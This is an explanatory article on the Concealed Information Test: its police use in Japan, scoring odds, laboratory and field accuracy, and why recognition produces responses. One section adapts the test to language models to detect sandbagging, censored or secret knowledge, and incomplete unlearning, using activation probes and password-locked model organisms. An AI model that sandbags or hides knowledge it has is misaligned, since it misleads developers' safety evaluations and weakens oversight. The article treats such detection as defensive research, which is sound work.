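# Using the Concealed Information Test to find knowledge that an AI model denies having

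## What is the Concealed Information Test, and how does it differ from a lie detector?

The Concealed Information Test checks whether someone recognizes a fact that they deny knowing. Psychologists devised it for criminal investigations, and police examiners usually run it on a polygraph, the instrument commonly called a lie detector. The examiner compares a person's responses to the true detail of an event with their responses to false details that would seem just as likely to anyone who was not there. A difference is evidence that the person remembers the true detail, and only indirectly evidence that they are lying. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applied the test's design to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can also hold information that they deny having.

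Suppose someone has stolen a ring from a shop, the police have kept that detail out of the news, and a suspect says he doesn't know what the thief took. An examiner attaches sensors to him and reads out five possibilities, pausing after each: a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch, a ring. To a man who had nothing to do with the theft, none of these should matter more than the others, but the thief knows he took the ring. If the suspect's body responds differently to "ring" than to the other four, and keeps doing so when the examiner repeats the list in another order, the examiner infers that he recognizes the ring. The example comes from *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019), by researchers at Japan's National Research Institute of Police Science. The paper describes the typical response to a recognized item as a rise in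 skin conductance (a measure of sweating) together with shallower breathing, a slower heart rate and a smaller pulse in the finger.

The ring is the critical item, the true detail among the options. The other four are decoys, false options that someone without the knowledge could not tell apart from the critical item. Recognition means responding differently to the critical item because of stored information about it. Concealment means answering as if one lacked knowledge that one has. Psychologists often call the critical item the "probe", which can be confusing because in machine learning a probe is a tool for reading a model's internal states.

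For decades psychologists called the Concealed Information Test the guilty knowledge test. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council report by a panel of American scientists, preferred "concealed information" because the method works even when the information is false, and because a person can hold the information without being guilty. For example, a bystander who saw the thief leave with the ring would also respond to the ring.

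### How Japanese police run the test

Japan is the only country whose police use the test widely. About 100 examiners there handle some 5,000 cases a year. They work in the forensic laboratories of the prefectural police and take no part in the investigations.

Examiners put much of their effort into making sure that an innocent person could not pick out the critical item. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) reports that they urge investigators to schedule the test early, before details of the crime spread, and search press reports and the investigation record for anything the suspect could have learned innocently. Someone who knows the critical item from a harmless source is called an informed innocent, and his response to the ring is no evidence that he stole it. Examiners also choose details that the culprit is likely to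 remember, because a test that asks about the colour of the shop's carpet, for example, could easily miss a thief who never noticed it.

Before the test, the examiner asks the examinee, who must consent to being tested, what he knows about the crime, and drops any detail he admits knowing. The examiner then attaches the sensors and runs a demonstration called the card test. The examinee picks one playing card from a handful, say the 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and privately memorizes its number. The examiner names the numbers one at a time, 20 to 30 seconds apart, and watches the recordings. This teaches the examinee how the real questions will go and shows the examiner how this examinee's body responds to something he recognizes. If his skin conductance jumps at the memorized card but his heart rate hardly changes, the examiner will pay more attention to skin conductance during the real test.

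Each real question has four to six items. Before running it, the examiner shows the examinee the question with all its items and checks that he understands them, still claims not to know which one is true, and has no private reason to worry about any of them. A man who bought a watch a few days ago may respond to "watch" even if he knows nothing about the theft. If he mentions the purchase, the examiner usually replaces the watch with another item or discards the question.

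Then the examiner reads out the items, again 20 to 30 seconds apart, and normally repeats the whole list three to five times in changed order, so that no item has the advantage of always coming first. Throughout, the examiner watches for countermeasures, which are things an examinee does to make the test fail. One known trick is to press the toes against the floor whenever a decoy comes up, which can produce a response to the decoy as large as the response to the ring.

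A full examination has four to seven such questions, each about a different detail: the stolen object, the time of the theft, the room, and where in the room the object lay. Japanese examiners judge each question separately, mostly by looking at the recorded curves, and never combine the results into a verdict of guilty or innocent. They do this because a suspect who recognizes the time and the address but not the spot where the ring lay may have driven the getaway car. Separate judgments also suit the searching test, in which the examiner does not know which option is true and uses the examinee's responses to find out, for instance to locate a missing weapon.

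### Comparison questioning

Most polygraph examiners outside Japan use a different technique, comparison questioning, which is what people usually mean by a lie detector test. The examiner mixes a direct accusation ("Did you rob the Mart last night?") with comparison questions about vague past misconduct ("Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?"). Nearly everyone has something to hide about the comparison question. In theory, an innocent examinee therefore worries at least as much about that question as about the accusation, which he can truthfully deny, while the thief reacts more to the accusation. But no bodily response is specific to lying. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, points out that in a real police investigation the "Did you do it?" question agitates honest suspects as well as deceptive ones,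 so both may respond similarly. The National Research Council panel noted that an innocent person's expectation of being falsely accused could in theory produce large and repeatable responses.

The panel also listed what must be true for a comparison-question result to indicate a lie. Lying about the relevant question must cause a mental state that the comparison question does not, that state must come with particular bodily changes, the polygraph must record those changes, and the scoring must identify them without mistaking something else for them. The Concealed Information Test requires fewer assumptions, and none about how guilt feels. The examinee must remember the detail, and remembering it must change how he responds to it.

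All polygraph techniques record the same bodily responses, and many things besides deception or concealment affect those responses. The National Research Council panel therefore found the similarities between the techniques more impressive than the differences. This seems right about the instrument, but the two tests handle such disturbances differently. In a Concealed Information Test, a frightened innocent man is afraid whether he hears "brooch" or "ring", so his fear largely cancels out when the examiner compares his responses. A lie detector test might instead compare his responses to an accusation of robbery and a question about petty theft in his youth. His fear does not cancel out there, because only the accusation can send him to prison.

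Scientific opinion mostly favors the Concealed Information Test over comparison questioning. *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* (Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, 2003) reports two surveys in which 77% of responding members of the Society for Psychophysiological Research and 72% of those of the American Psychological Association considered the test's principles scientifically sound. The respondents did not think the same of comparison questioning. Such surveys measure how plausible experts find the test's logic, not how often the test is correct in police use. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) notes that the panel concluded in 2003 that comparison questioning had above-chance accuracy, a weak scientific basis and an unknown error rate. Proponents of comparison questioning claim an accuracy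 of 90% or better.

The Concealed Information Test has a cleaner logic than a lie detector test, but it can be used in fewer situations. It needs a specific event and details of it that outsiders do not know. An agency that wants to ask its employees whether they have ever passed on secrets has no such detail to place among decoys, so the National Research Council panel considered the format unusable for typical security screening.

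### Scoring, and the odds for an innocent examinee

The American psychologist David Lykken, whose articles of 1959 and 1960 brought the test to wide attention, also devised its simplest scoring rule. After each pass through a question's items, the examiner ranks the responses by size. The examinee gets 2 points if the critical item drew the largest response, 1 point if it drew the second largest, and 0 otherwise. The examiner combines the points over all passes and infers that the examinee recognized the critical items if the result exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand.

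The rule is useful because it lets us calculate how an examinee who doesn't know the answers will score. Suppose each question has five options. The chance that such an examinee responds most strongly to the critical item is one in five. With six different questions, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations of strongest responses, all equally likely. The critical item draws the strongest response on all six questions in one of these combinations, on exactly five questions in 24, and on exactly four in 240. The chance of this happening on four or more questions is therefore 265 in 15,625, or about 1.7%, and the chance of it happening on all six is about 1 in 15,600.

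Lykken's points change the numbers a little because second places count as well. The same man will average 3.6 points out of a possible 12. He reaches 8 or more about 3% of the time and 9 or more just under 1% of the time. An examiner who wants to protect the innocent more strongly can raise the threshold, which means missing more people who do recognize the items, or ask more questions. With ten questions, someone who knows nothing has only a 0.6% chance of six or more hits. This is what Ben-Shakhar and Elaad mean when they write that the innocent examinee's risk depends only on the number of questions and options, provided that nothing has leaked. No comparable calculation exists for comparison questioning, because nobody can say in advance how often an honest man will react more to an accusation than to a question about his past.

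The calculation rests on two assumptions, and the test is only as good as they are.

One requirement is that no option stands out to someone without the knowledge. Suppose the critical items are slightly more striking or easier to guess than the decoys, so that an ignorant examinee responds most strongly to them two times in five instead of one in five. The chance of four or more hits in six questions then rises from 1.7% to about 18%. The extreme case is the informed innocent, an innocent person who already knows the critical items, because they stand out to him every time.

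The other assumption is that the questions are independent, so that a hit on one doesn't make a hit on the next more likely. Repeating a single question violates this assumption badly. If the thief took a watch, an innocent man who had just bought one might respond to "watch" all five times the question is asked, and the five hits would reflect one coincidence. Related questions can also violate it. An examinee who guesses that the burglar came in through a window may then respond to whichever tool opens windows.

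The famous odds describe a test that pools many different questions, as laboratory researchers usually do. The Japanese police judge each question alone, so they can't multiply the odds across questions, and an ignorant examinee has a one in five chance of responding most to the ring. Protection against a false result has to come from the consistency of the difference over repeated passes and from the examiner's checks beforehand. Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka acknowledge this drawback, citing an experiment in which asking twelve different questions once distinguished knowing from ignorant examinees much better than asking one question twelve times.

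Another weakness of Lykken's rule is that ranks ignore the size of the responses. A response three times as large as the runner-up earns the same 2 points as one that is barely larger, and some item always gets the 2 points, even in a pass where the examiner sees no clear response to anything. Researchers therefore often use the effect size d, the difference between two averages expressed in standard deviations. Five passes through five items give five responses to the ring and twenty to the decoys. If skin conductance averages 0.8 units for the ring and 0.5 for the decoys, and individual responses scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, then d is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. For measures that fall on recognition, such as heart rate, researchers flip the sign. The same statistic can also compare two groups of people, such as the average scores of examinees who know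 the critical items and examinees who do not, so the meaning of a given d depends on which comparison it refers to.

### The same problem in a language model

When a language model answers a question wrongly or says it does not know, it may lack the answer, or it may have the answer but produce something else because of its training or instructions. The output can be identical in both cases, which is Dingeto's reason for borrowing a test from forensic psychology.

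The ambiguity matters most when someone relies on the model's ignorance. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help with tasks such as building a biological weapon, and they treat poor results as evidence of safety. That evidence would be worthless if the model were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it can. A similar worry applies to unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as hazardous biology. Afterwards, the developer wants to confirm that the model has lost the knowledge and hasn't merely stopped expressing it.

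Censored topics are a third case, in which a developer trains a model to claim ignorance of an event that its training text described at length. A developer, or someone who has tampered with a model, can also train it to keep one particular secret. *Seamless Deception* (2026) had models trained to conceal knowledge write short stories on unrelated subjects, then trained a classifier to distinguish these stories from those of the unmodified models. Such a classifier may detect that a model is concealing something, but it does not identify what. The Concealed Information Test instead starts with a particular question and its possible answers, and checks whether the model recognizes the right one.

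Skin electrodes can't be used on a model, but an auditor who can run the model on their own computers can record its internal numbers, called activations, which are much more detailed. A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a long list of these numbers, then recalculates the list in one layer after another until it predicts the next word. An activation probe is a simple classifier, or a single direction in the space of these numbers, used to read some property from them. To build one, a researcher might record the activations for many correct and many incorrect answers, then subtract the average of the incorrect ones from the average of the correct ones. This gives a direction from "incorrect" towards "correct", and the researcher can measure how far along it the activations for a new answer lie. Dingeto's test uses a probe of this general kind in place of the polygraph.

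Testing whether such a method works requires cases where the truth is known. Psychologists create these cases with mock crimes. In one Japanese experiment, 80 participants stole a ring on the researchers' instructions and 72 others did not, so the researchers knew who should respond. AI researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known fault. One common design answers correctly when the prompt contains a password and wrongly when it does not. The researcher can enter the password to confirm that the model knows the answer, then leave it out and see whether the detection method still finds the knowledge.

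Papers on both people and models often summarize a detector's performance as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The positive cases might be questions whose answers the model knows and hides, and the negative cases questions it cannot answer. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it does not depend on any threshold, but it therefore does not show how many false alarms an auditor would get at the threshold they chose.

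The one-in-five calculation has a counterpart for models, but here researchers can measure the figure instead of assuming it. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time. A probe may do better than that even on questions the model does not know, for example because correct options tend to be more detailed than the decoys. Dingeto therefore measures how often the readout picks the right option on questions the model does not know, and judges recognition against this rate, which Dingeto calls the unknown-item baseline.

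## How accurate is the test on people?

In mock-crime experiments, the Concealed Information Test identifies roughly four in five of the people who know the critical items and wrongly flags about one in twenty of those who don't. In two studies of real cases in Israel, false alarms were about as rare, but the test missed 20% of the guilty suspects in one study and 42% in the other. Laboratory evidence is much more plentiful and reliable than field evidence, mainly because experimenters know who committed the crime and police usually don't.

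### Laboratory experiments

In his 1959 experiment, Lykken had some participants commit one or two mock crimes and others commit none, then tested everyone using only skin conductance. He detected 88% of the guilty and misclassified none of the innocent. A year later he built a test from 25 biographical details and detected all 20 participants.

Accuracy was lower in later studies. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad describe a 1990 review of ten experiments, in which researchers correctly classified 84% of 248 guilty participants and 94% of 208 innocent ones. In a larger 2001 review, which covered 50 groups of participants, the figures were 76% and 83%.

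Percentages like these are hard to compare, because an examiner can always catch more of the guilty by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad therefore converted the skin conductance results of 80 laboratory studies, with 5,198 participants, into effect sizes. The average d was 1.55, which combines studies that compared guilty with innocent people and studies that compared critical items with decoys. On the same scale, the 2001 review's percentages correspond to a d of about 1.7. Those of the smallest review, which covered ten experiments, correspond to the highest d, about 2.5.

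Even with a d of 1.55, the scores of knowing and ignorant examinees overlap a lot, although a d of 0.8 already counts as large by Cohen's widely used rule of thumb. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the examiner sets a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the ignorant, a d of 1.55 means catching only 46% of those who know. Catching 93% would require a d of about 3.1.

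The test's accuracy also depends on what is measured. In 2014, researchers pooled laboratory studies of skin conductance, respiration, heart rate and the P300. The P300 is a brain wave that scalp electrodes detect roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something significant to them. The last column of the table uses the same bell-curve assumption as above.

| Measure | Average d | Knowing examinees caught, at 5% false alarms |
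|---|---|---|
| P300 | 1.89 | 60% |
| Skin conductance | 1.55 | 46% |
| Respiration | 1.11 | 30% |
| Heart rate | 0.89 | 23% |

The P300 was more accurate than skin conductance only in tests on personal details, such as the examinee's own name or date of birth. It had no clear advantage in tests on mock crimes.

Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, in *Decoding deception with the P300* (2025), repeated the analysis for the P300 with 16 additional studies and found a lower average effect, 1.59 over 54 studies or experimental conditions. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall, runs from 0.31 to 2.87. These limits correspond to an AUC of about 0.59, which is barely better than guessing, and one of 0.98, which is close to perfect. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well any particular version of the test will work.

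In the few brain-scanning studies that classified individuals, scans correctly identified about 86% of people with the knowledge and 92% of those without it, according to a summary cited by Ben-Shakhar. This is no better than a good combination of cheaper measures. People also tend to respond more slowly to items they recognize, and recording reaction times is cheaper still because it requires only a computer. In one experiment, reaction times and errors did slightly better than brain waves. Findings are mixed, however, on whether reaction times add anything to bodily measures.

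### What makes the test more accurate

Asking more different questions makes the test much more accurate, at least with skin conductance. In Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's data, experiments with five or more different questions had an average d of 2.35, against 1.29 for those with fewer. Repeating the same questions added almost nothing once they accounted for the number of different questions. They had reported in 1997 that repeating questions worked about as well as asking different ones, but in their 2002 rerun, the twelve-question experiment mentioned earlier, different questions clearly worked better.

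A simple model shows why. Suppose that recognizing an item raises the examinee's response by 1 unit on average, and that two kinds of variation obscure this difference. Every response contains random noise, with a standard deviation of 1. Each question also has its own effect that recurs whenever the examiner asks it, perhaps because one decoy reminds the examinee of his mother's brooch. These effects have a standard deviation of 0.5.

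Asking one question twelve times averages out the noise but not the quirk, so the standard deviation of the final score is √(0.25 + 1/12), or about 0.58. Asking twelve different questions averages out both and lowers the standard deviation to √(1.25/12), or about 0.32. The thief's expected score is then 3.1 standard deviations above that of someone who knows nothing, instead of 1.7.

Repeating the same question has two other disadvantages. Bodily responses fade as an examinee hears the same items again, and a thief who never noticed the one detail in question will pass however often the examiner asks about it. If the examiner asks about twelve different details instead, a thief who missed one of them removes only a twelfth of the evidence.

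Knappe and colleagues did not find the same benefit from asking more questions for the P300. Most of the experiments they pooled used only one question, and the number of questions explained little once they accounted for other differences between studies. Extra questions may help less with the P300 because it fades less with repetition than skin conductance does.

The test is also more accurate on participants who have a reason to beat it, with an average d of 1.84 against 1.36 for the rest. Experimenters create this motivation by offering money, threatening a punishment, or telling participants that only people with high intelligence and self-control can escape detection. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad suggest that anything that makes the critical items more significant to the examinee will strengthen his response to them.

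This is encouraging for police use, where examinees have far more at stake. Two older experiments were designed to come closer to those conditions. In one, researchers gave Israeli police trainees a card test, telling some that it was only an equipment check and others that it would show whether they were suitable for the force. Skin responses revealed the chosen card about equally often in both groups. In the other, threatening to give an electric shock to anyone classified as guilty made no difference to detection. Neither experiment put anyone at risk of prison, but the results make it less likely that the test stops working under stress.

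The results also depend on the kind of item. With skin conductance, tests on memorized cards and code words gave values of about 1.1 to 1.3, personal details gave 1.58, and mock crimes gave 2.09. With the P300, Knappe and colleagues found the reverse, with 1.95 for personal details and only 1.11 for mock crimes. The P300 result is what one would expect, because one's own name is easier to recognize than the colour of a stolen envelope. Mock crimes may do better with skin conductance partly because those experiments tended to ask more questions and motivate their participants more.

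Ben-Shakhar and Elaad also looked at the mock-crime experiments with the most favourable design, in which motivated participants answered "no" aloud to at least five different questions. These ten conditions averaged a d of 3.12, which is a fair estimate of how well the test can perform at its best, but not of how well it performs in an ordinary criminal case.

### Results from police work

The two Israeli studies, published in 1990 and 1992, examined tests that the police had given to real suspects. In the 1990 study, which used only skin conductance, the test wrongly flagged 2% of innocent suspects and missed 42% of guilty ones. In the 1992 study, which also used respiration, the figures were 5% and 20%. When Ben-Shakhar and Elaad reanalysed both studies using skin conductance alone, they found an average d of 1.49, well below the 2.09 for mock crimes.

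The police used the test under conditions that made it less likely to work. They asked roughly two questions per suspect, immediately after a comparison-question test, when the suspects' bodily responses had probably already begun to fade.

The shortage of questions alone could produce this pattern of errors. An examiner with two questions, each with five options, might infer recognition only if the critical item draws the strongest response on both. This rule would flag an ignorant suspect 4% of the time. A guilty suspect who responds most strongly to the critical item three times in four would do so on both questions only 56% of the time, so the examiner would miss 44% of such suspects. With six questions and a threshold of four hits, the examiner would miss only 17% of them and flag 1.7% of ignorant suspects. The Israeli examiners did not use exactly this rule, but anyone with only two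 questions must choose between many misses and many false alarms. Some of the guilty suspects may also have forgotten the details or never noticed them.

Field studies are rare because researchers seldom have independent proof of who committed the crime. They can use confessions instead, but Ben-Shakhar points out that confessions may depend on the test result. Suppose the police test 100 guilty suspects and the test catches 60. The investigators press those 60 hard, and 30 confess. They lose interest in the other 40, and only 2 of those confess. A researcher who studies only cases confirmed by confession will then find 32 guilty suspects, 30 of whom failed the test, and report that the test detects 94% of the guilty, when it actually detects 60%.

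Ben-Shakhar considers Japan the natural place for better studies, because examiners there have scientific training, work separately from the investigation and do not use the test to extract confessions. *Meta-analysis of mock-crime experimental studies and field studies using the Concealed Information Test* (Zaitsu, 2014) compared skin conductance in nine Japanese mock-crime studies and four Japanese field studies. The average effect size (d) was 2.35 in the laboratory and 3.16 in the field, or 2.47 after Zaitsu removed an outlier from the field data. The difference was not statistically significant, and Zaitsu concluded that mock crimes represent real cases adequately.

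These results suggest that the Israeli figures reflect how the Israeli police used the test more than a general weakness of the test outside the laboratory. But the four field studies covered only 116 people, and the 95% confidence interval for their average effect size, 1.99 to 4.33, is too wide to show that the test works equally well in the field and in the laboratory. The reliability of the field effect sizes also depends on how good the evidence was about who was guilty.

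One way around this problem is to use the card test that Japanese examiners run as a demonstration, where the right answer is known to be the card the suspect picked. In a 2016 study, Zaitsu compared the card tests of real suspects with those of laboratory participants, and later researchers cite the result as evidence that laboratory findings apply in practice. The comparison can show that a suspect's body responds normally in a police station, but it can't show that a burglar will remember details of the crime, such as which drawer he opened.

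*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* reports another Japanese result, in which 36 police polygraphers judged recordings from the mock ring theft without knowing who had taken the ring. They called 20.4% of the cases inconclusive. In the rest, they correctly identified 86.4% of the thieves and 94.5% of the innocent people. If inconclusive results were equally common among thieves and innocent people, the examiners identified about 69% of all the thieves.

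This result is sometimes cited alongside field evidence because the judges were practising examiners, but the recordings came from a laboratory. It does show that the examiners' method of judging by eye is sound. A simple formula that averages d over four bodily measures gave nearly identical results on the same recordings, and machine-learning classifiers did no better than the formula. The result is also respectable for a single question repeated five times.

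### Objections to the evidence

Nearly all the laboratory participants were healthy university students, unlike many criminal suspects. Knappe and colleagues note that drug use, depression and cognitive impairment, all common among prisoners, alter the P300. Age may also affect accuracy. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity on the concealed information test* (2026), Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues gave two card tests to 28 people aged 62 to 80. The participants knew the number on the card in one test but not in the other. Respiration did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.44. Heart rate worked only after the researchers saw that responses lasted longer than expected and adjusted the analysis. Nine of the 28 showed no skin response in at least one test. For the other 19, skin conductance reached an AUC of 0.75.

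Orthey and colleagues compare that AUC of 0.75 with the 0.85 typical of the literature, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of age. The higher figure comes from tests of mock crimes and personal details, which are easier to detect with skin conductance than a memorized card. Card tests on younger people gave a d of 1.1 to 1.3, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.8. The more serious problem is that a third of participants gave no usable skin response. Zaitsu's comparison best answers the objection about students, because it includes real suspects, whose responses looked similar. That answer applies much better to skin conductance than to the P300, for which Knappe and colleagues found no field studies.

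P300 research also depends heavily on one laboratory, the psychologist J. Peter Rosenfeld's. Ben-Shakhar wrote in 2012 that this laboratory had produced 80% of the P300 studies in the meta-analysis then under way. The newer collection is more varied, but Rosenfeld's name still appears on at least 24 of the 54 entries that Knappe and colleagues list.

In their tables, the entries for personal details that name Rosenfeld have a simple average of about 2.05 and the others about 2.02, and some of the strongest results come from independent groups. For mock crimes in which participants did not try to beat the test, the six entries that name him average about 1.9 and the other eleven about 1.05. The comparison is rough, because he may be an unlisted co-author of some of the others and the groups used different procedures. Still, it suggests that the P300 can reliably detect whether someone recognizes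 their own name, but that its accuracy for details of a crime remains in doubt.

Another objection is that the meta-analyses left out many results. Knappe and colleagues kept 54 of the 90 studies or conditions they found. They dropped, for example, experiments in which participants only imagined or planned a crime, and those in which innocent participants had learned the critical items. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad also excluded informed innocents, as well as participants who used countermeasures, drugs or alcohol. These exclusions are reasonable for measuring how well the test works under standard conditions, but they leave several of the things most likely to go wrong in a real case out of the averages.

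Some exclusions make the test look worse. Knappe and colleagues dropped studies with perfect hit rates because perfect separation has no finite d. The same rule would exclude *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories Using a P300-Based Concealed-Information Test* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2014). That study tested people on things they had done in everyday life, which is closer to a criminal's memory than a list learned in a laboratory. It correctly separated all 12 people who had the memories from the 12 who did not. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad kept four perfect studies and assigned each an error rate of 0.5% in both groups. They called this conservative, but it gives each study a d of about 5.2, which raises their average.

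Selective publication seems to be a smaller problem for skin conductance. Fourteen studies that had not appeared in refereed journals had an average effect size of 1.46, close to the overall 1.55. The P300 evidence is less reassuring, because Knappe and colleagues included only peer-reviewed articles and found a slight, statistically uncertain decline in effect sizes over the years.

Researchers also disagree about how often police can use the test. One researcher estimated that examiners could have used it in only 13.1% of the FBI cases in which they used a polygraph, because the others had too few details that the culprit would remember and the public did not know. Ben-Shakhar finds this hard to reconcile with the roughly 5,000 tests given each year in Japan. He thinks habit and training explain more of the difference between the two countries, and cites a report that only 5 of the 20 certified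 polygraph schools in the United States formally teach the test.

He is probably right that habit matters, but the two numbers don't contradict each other. The Japanese figure is a count of tests, so it doesn't measure the share of cases in which the police could have used one. The FBI estimate was also based on the assumption that a test needs at least four different questions. Japanese examiners can work with fewer because they judge each question separately, and they also run searching tests. *The Concealed Information Test in the Laboratory Versus Japanese Field Practice* (2015) identifies this focus on single questions as a key reason the Japanese police can use the test in real investigations.

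Having fewer questions weakens the protection against error. *What's on your mind?* (2014) notes that examiners can set the risk of a false accusation very low in advance, but only if they have enough questions. Police can increase the share of cases with four good questions by recording more details at the scene and keeping them out of the news.

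## Why does recognition produce a measurable response, in people and in language models?

People respond to the critical item mainly because it matters more to them than the decoys do, and they respond whether or not they want to hide it. Trying to hide the recognition seems to add further responses, mostly in breathing and heart rate. In a language model, several measures of output and activations tend to differ between things the model knows and things it doesn't, but for different reasons. One measure may differ because the model has seen a text before, and another because it treats an answer as true. The model can also work out some answers when asked.

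### The orienting response

When something new or important happens, people briefly stop what they are doing and attend to it. Psychologists call this the orienting response. It widens the pupils and causes the changes in sweating, breathing and heart rate that police examiners look for. If the same thing keeps happening, the response fades, which is called habituation. The Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov noted that things that are especially significant to a person produce a stronger orienting response that fades more slowly.

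Lykken used this idea to explain his test, saying that the thief orients more strongly to the word "ring" than to the decoys because it has a special significance for him.

Ben-Shakhar lists several findings that support this account. The bodily changes match those of orienting, and they fade as the test goes on. The difference between responses to the critical item and to the decoys also grows when the critical item comes up less often, as one would expect if rarity attracts attention. Finally, psychologists think that orienting helps people process whatever caught their attention, so a stronger response should go with better memory. Several experiments found that the test does work better on participants who later recall more of the details.

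Memory alone doesn't determine the size of the response, however. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, had 20 people steal a CD from a locked desk drawer and look at the pictures on it at home. A week later, the researchers tested them on two details they had needed for the task (the CD and its contents) and two they had merely come across (the type of room and the pendant on the drawer key). Participants remembered both kinds of detail equally well, but their skin responded more strongly to the CD and its contents. Skin conductance seems to depend on how deeply someone processed a detail at the time, as well as on whether they still remember it. The P300 brain wave did not differ significantly between the two kinds of detail, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with only 20 participants.

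Other results are hard to explain by orienting at all. Ben-Shakhar points out that the heart normally slows for 1 to 5 seconds during an orienting response and then recovers, but after a critical item it may stay slow for 15 seconds. Orienting theory also predicts that a critical item will alter a person's startle reflex more than a decoy does. Researchers who tested this prediction did not find this effect, and suggested that participants were inhibiting a response.

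### The effort to hide

A thief who feels himself react to the word "ring" may try to calm down, which psychologists call arousal inhibition. Trying to suppress arousal also produces bodily changes, and these resemble the response the examiner is looking for.

This effect is difficult to separate from orienting. Researchers can compare people who want to hide the ring with people who don't, but the second group may also care less about the ring, which would weaken their orienting response. *Orienting versus inhibition in the Concealed Information Test* (2016) avoided this problem by making the crime details important to everyone. Some participants played suspects who wanted to hide what they knew, and others played witnesses who wanted the test to reveal it. All stayed silent during the test, so nobody had to lie. Skin conductance rose by a similar amount in both groups, but heart rate slowed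 and breathing became shallower only in the suspects.

klein Selle, Verschuere and colleagues (2017), in *Unraveling the roles of orienting and inhibition in the Concealed Information Test*, repeated the comparison with 109 students and details of their own identity. They promised 55 of the students about $3 for keeping their identity hidden and the other 54 the same amount for letting the test find it. The table gives the AUC for each measure.

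| Measure | Students trying to conceal | Students trying to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Respiration | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Heart rate | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Heart rate was useless when students wanted the test to identify them. Their AUC for respiration, 0.26, is below 0.5 because they breathed more, instead of less, when they saw their own details. Skin conductance worked in both groups, and students had little success suppressing it. Only 6 of the 55 concealers kept it low enough to earn the bonus, which depended on skin conductance alone.

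The study also compared highly significant details, such as the student's name and mother's name, with less significant ones, such as age and field of study. Skin conductance was higher for the more significant details, as orienting theory predicts. Respiration and heart rate responded about equally to both. klein Selle and colleagues conclude that skin conductance reflects orienting, while respiration and heart rate reflect the effort to inhibit arousal.

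The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is very strong, with the data favouring a difference between the groups by more than a million to one for both respiration and heart rate. The evidence that hiding has no effect on skin conductance is much weaker, at about three to one, and the AUC was somewhat higher among the concealers. The students in the other group were trying to make the test succeed, and eleven of them admitted altering their breathing on purpose. The rest also breathed more at their own details, though the effect was smaller. Because this group was not a neutral comparison, the experiment doesn't show how someone with no stake in the outcome would breathe.

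The eyes show a similar split. *Orienting versus inhibition* (2023) links pupil size to orienting, and blinks and fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point) to inhibition. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* (Foucher and Huckauf, 2026) found the same pattern with a live observer who posed as a mind reader. Participants picked a card and then tried to reveal it to him, conceal it, or make him think they had picked another. Their pupils widened at the chosen card even when they were concealing it. Concealment also made them blink less and look at fewer points for longer, especially when looking at the observer.

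Results for the P300 are less consistent. In *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 20 students stole a pair of earrings and then tried to suppress their reactions, while 20 others watched a video of the theft and reacted naturally. A brain wave of the P300 type, which peaked about 590 milliseconds after the item appeared, was larger for the earrings than for the decoys in both groups. The difference was 7.4 microvolts in those who reacted naturally and 1.7 in those who tried to suppress their reactions. Two earlier experiments also found a larger difference among people who weren't hiding anything, one found the opposite, and another found about the same difference in both groups. It seems fairly safe to say that the P300 can show recognition in people who aren't trying to hide it, but it's unclear whether concealment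 makes the response stronger or weaker.

Feng and colleagues also found a slow wave at the front of the head, nearly two seconds after the item appeared. It differed between the earrings and the decoys only in the students who were suppressing their reactions, and it was stronger in students who reported more effort. This could be a direct sign of inhibition, but the researchers had not planned this analysis. The groups also differed in more than their instructions, because only one had committed the theft.

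### Why recognition slows people's answers

Reaction times have a different explanation. In the usual version of the test, the examinee first learns a few harmless words, called targets. He must then press a "familiar" button for the targets and an "unfamiliar" button for everything else. When his own surname appears, his first impulse is to press "familiar", and overcoming it takes time. Psychologists call the clash between this impulse and the instruction a response conflict.

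A 2015 experiment supports this explanation. Participants admitted knowing half of the critical items and denied knowing the other half. Skin conductance revealed the items in both cases, but reaction times depended on whether participants denied knowing the item.

klein Selle, Or and colleagues (2023), in *The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times*, tested whether conflict explains all of the slowing. They fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance and tested people online, keeping 292 for the analysis. The critical items were names or cities from the participants' own lives. One group classified each word as "familiar" or "unfamiliar" and so had to deny recognizing their own details. The other classified the same words as "city" or "name". Calling your home town a city is no lie, so this task should not cause a conflict.

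The participants who had to deny familiarity responded 36 milliseconds more slowly to their own details than to the decoys, compared with 23 milliseconds in the other group. The AUCs, calculated against simulated results for people without the knowledge, were 0.84 and 0.74 respectively. Conflict therefore seems to cause about a third of the slowing. The researchers suggest that orienting may account for the rest, since something that catches your attention can briefly interrupt what you are doing.

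These figures don't show how the test would work on someone with nothing to hide, because the researchers told both groups to conceal their personal details. The city-or-name task only removed the need to press a false answer. The analysis also excluded nearly 40% of the 479 people who entered the study, most often because they never finished the test. The final groups had 131 and 161 people, so the harder task may have lost more participants, and those who remained might have been unusually good at it.

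### Does the examinee need to be hiding anything?

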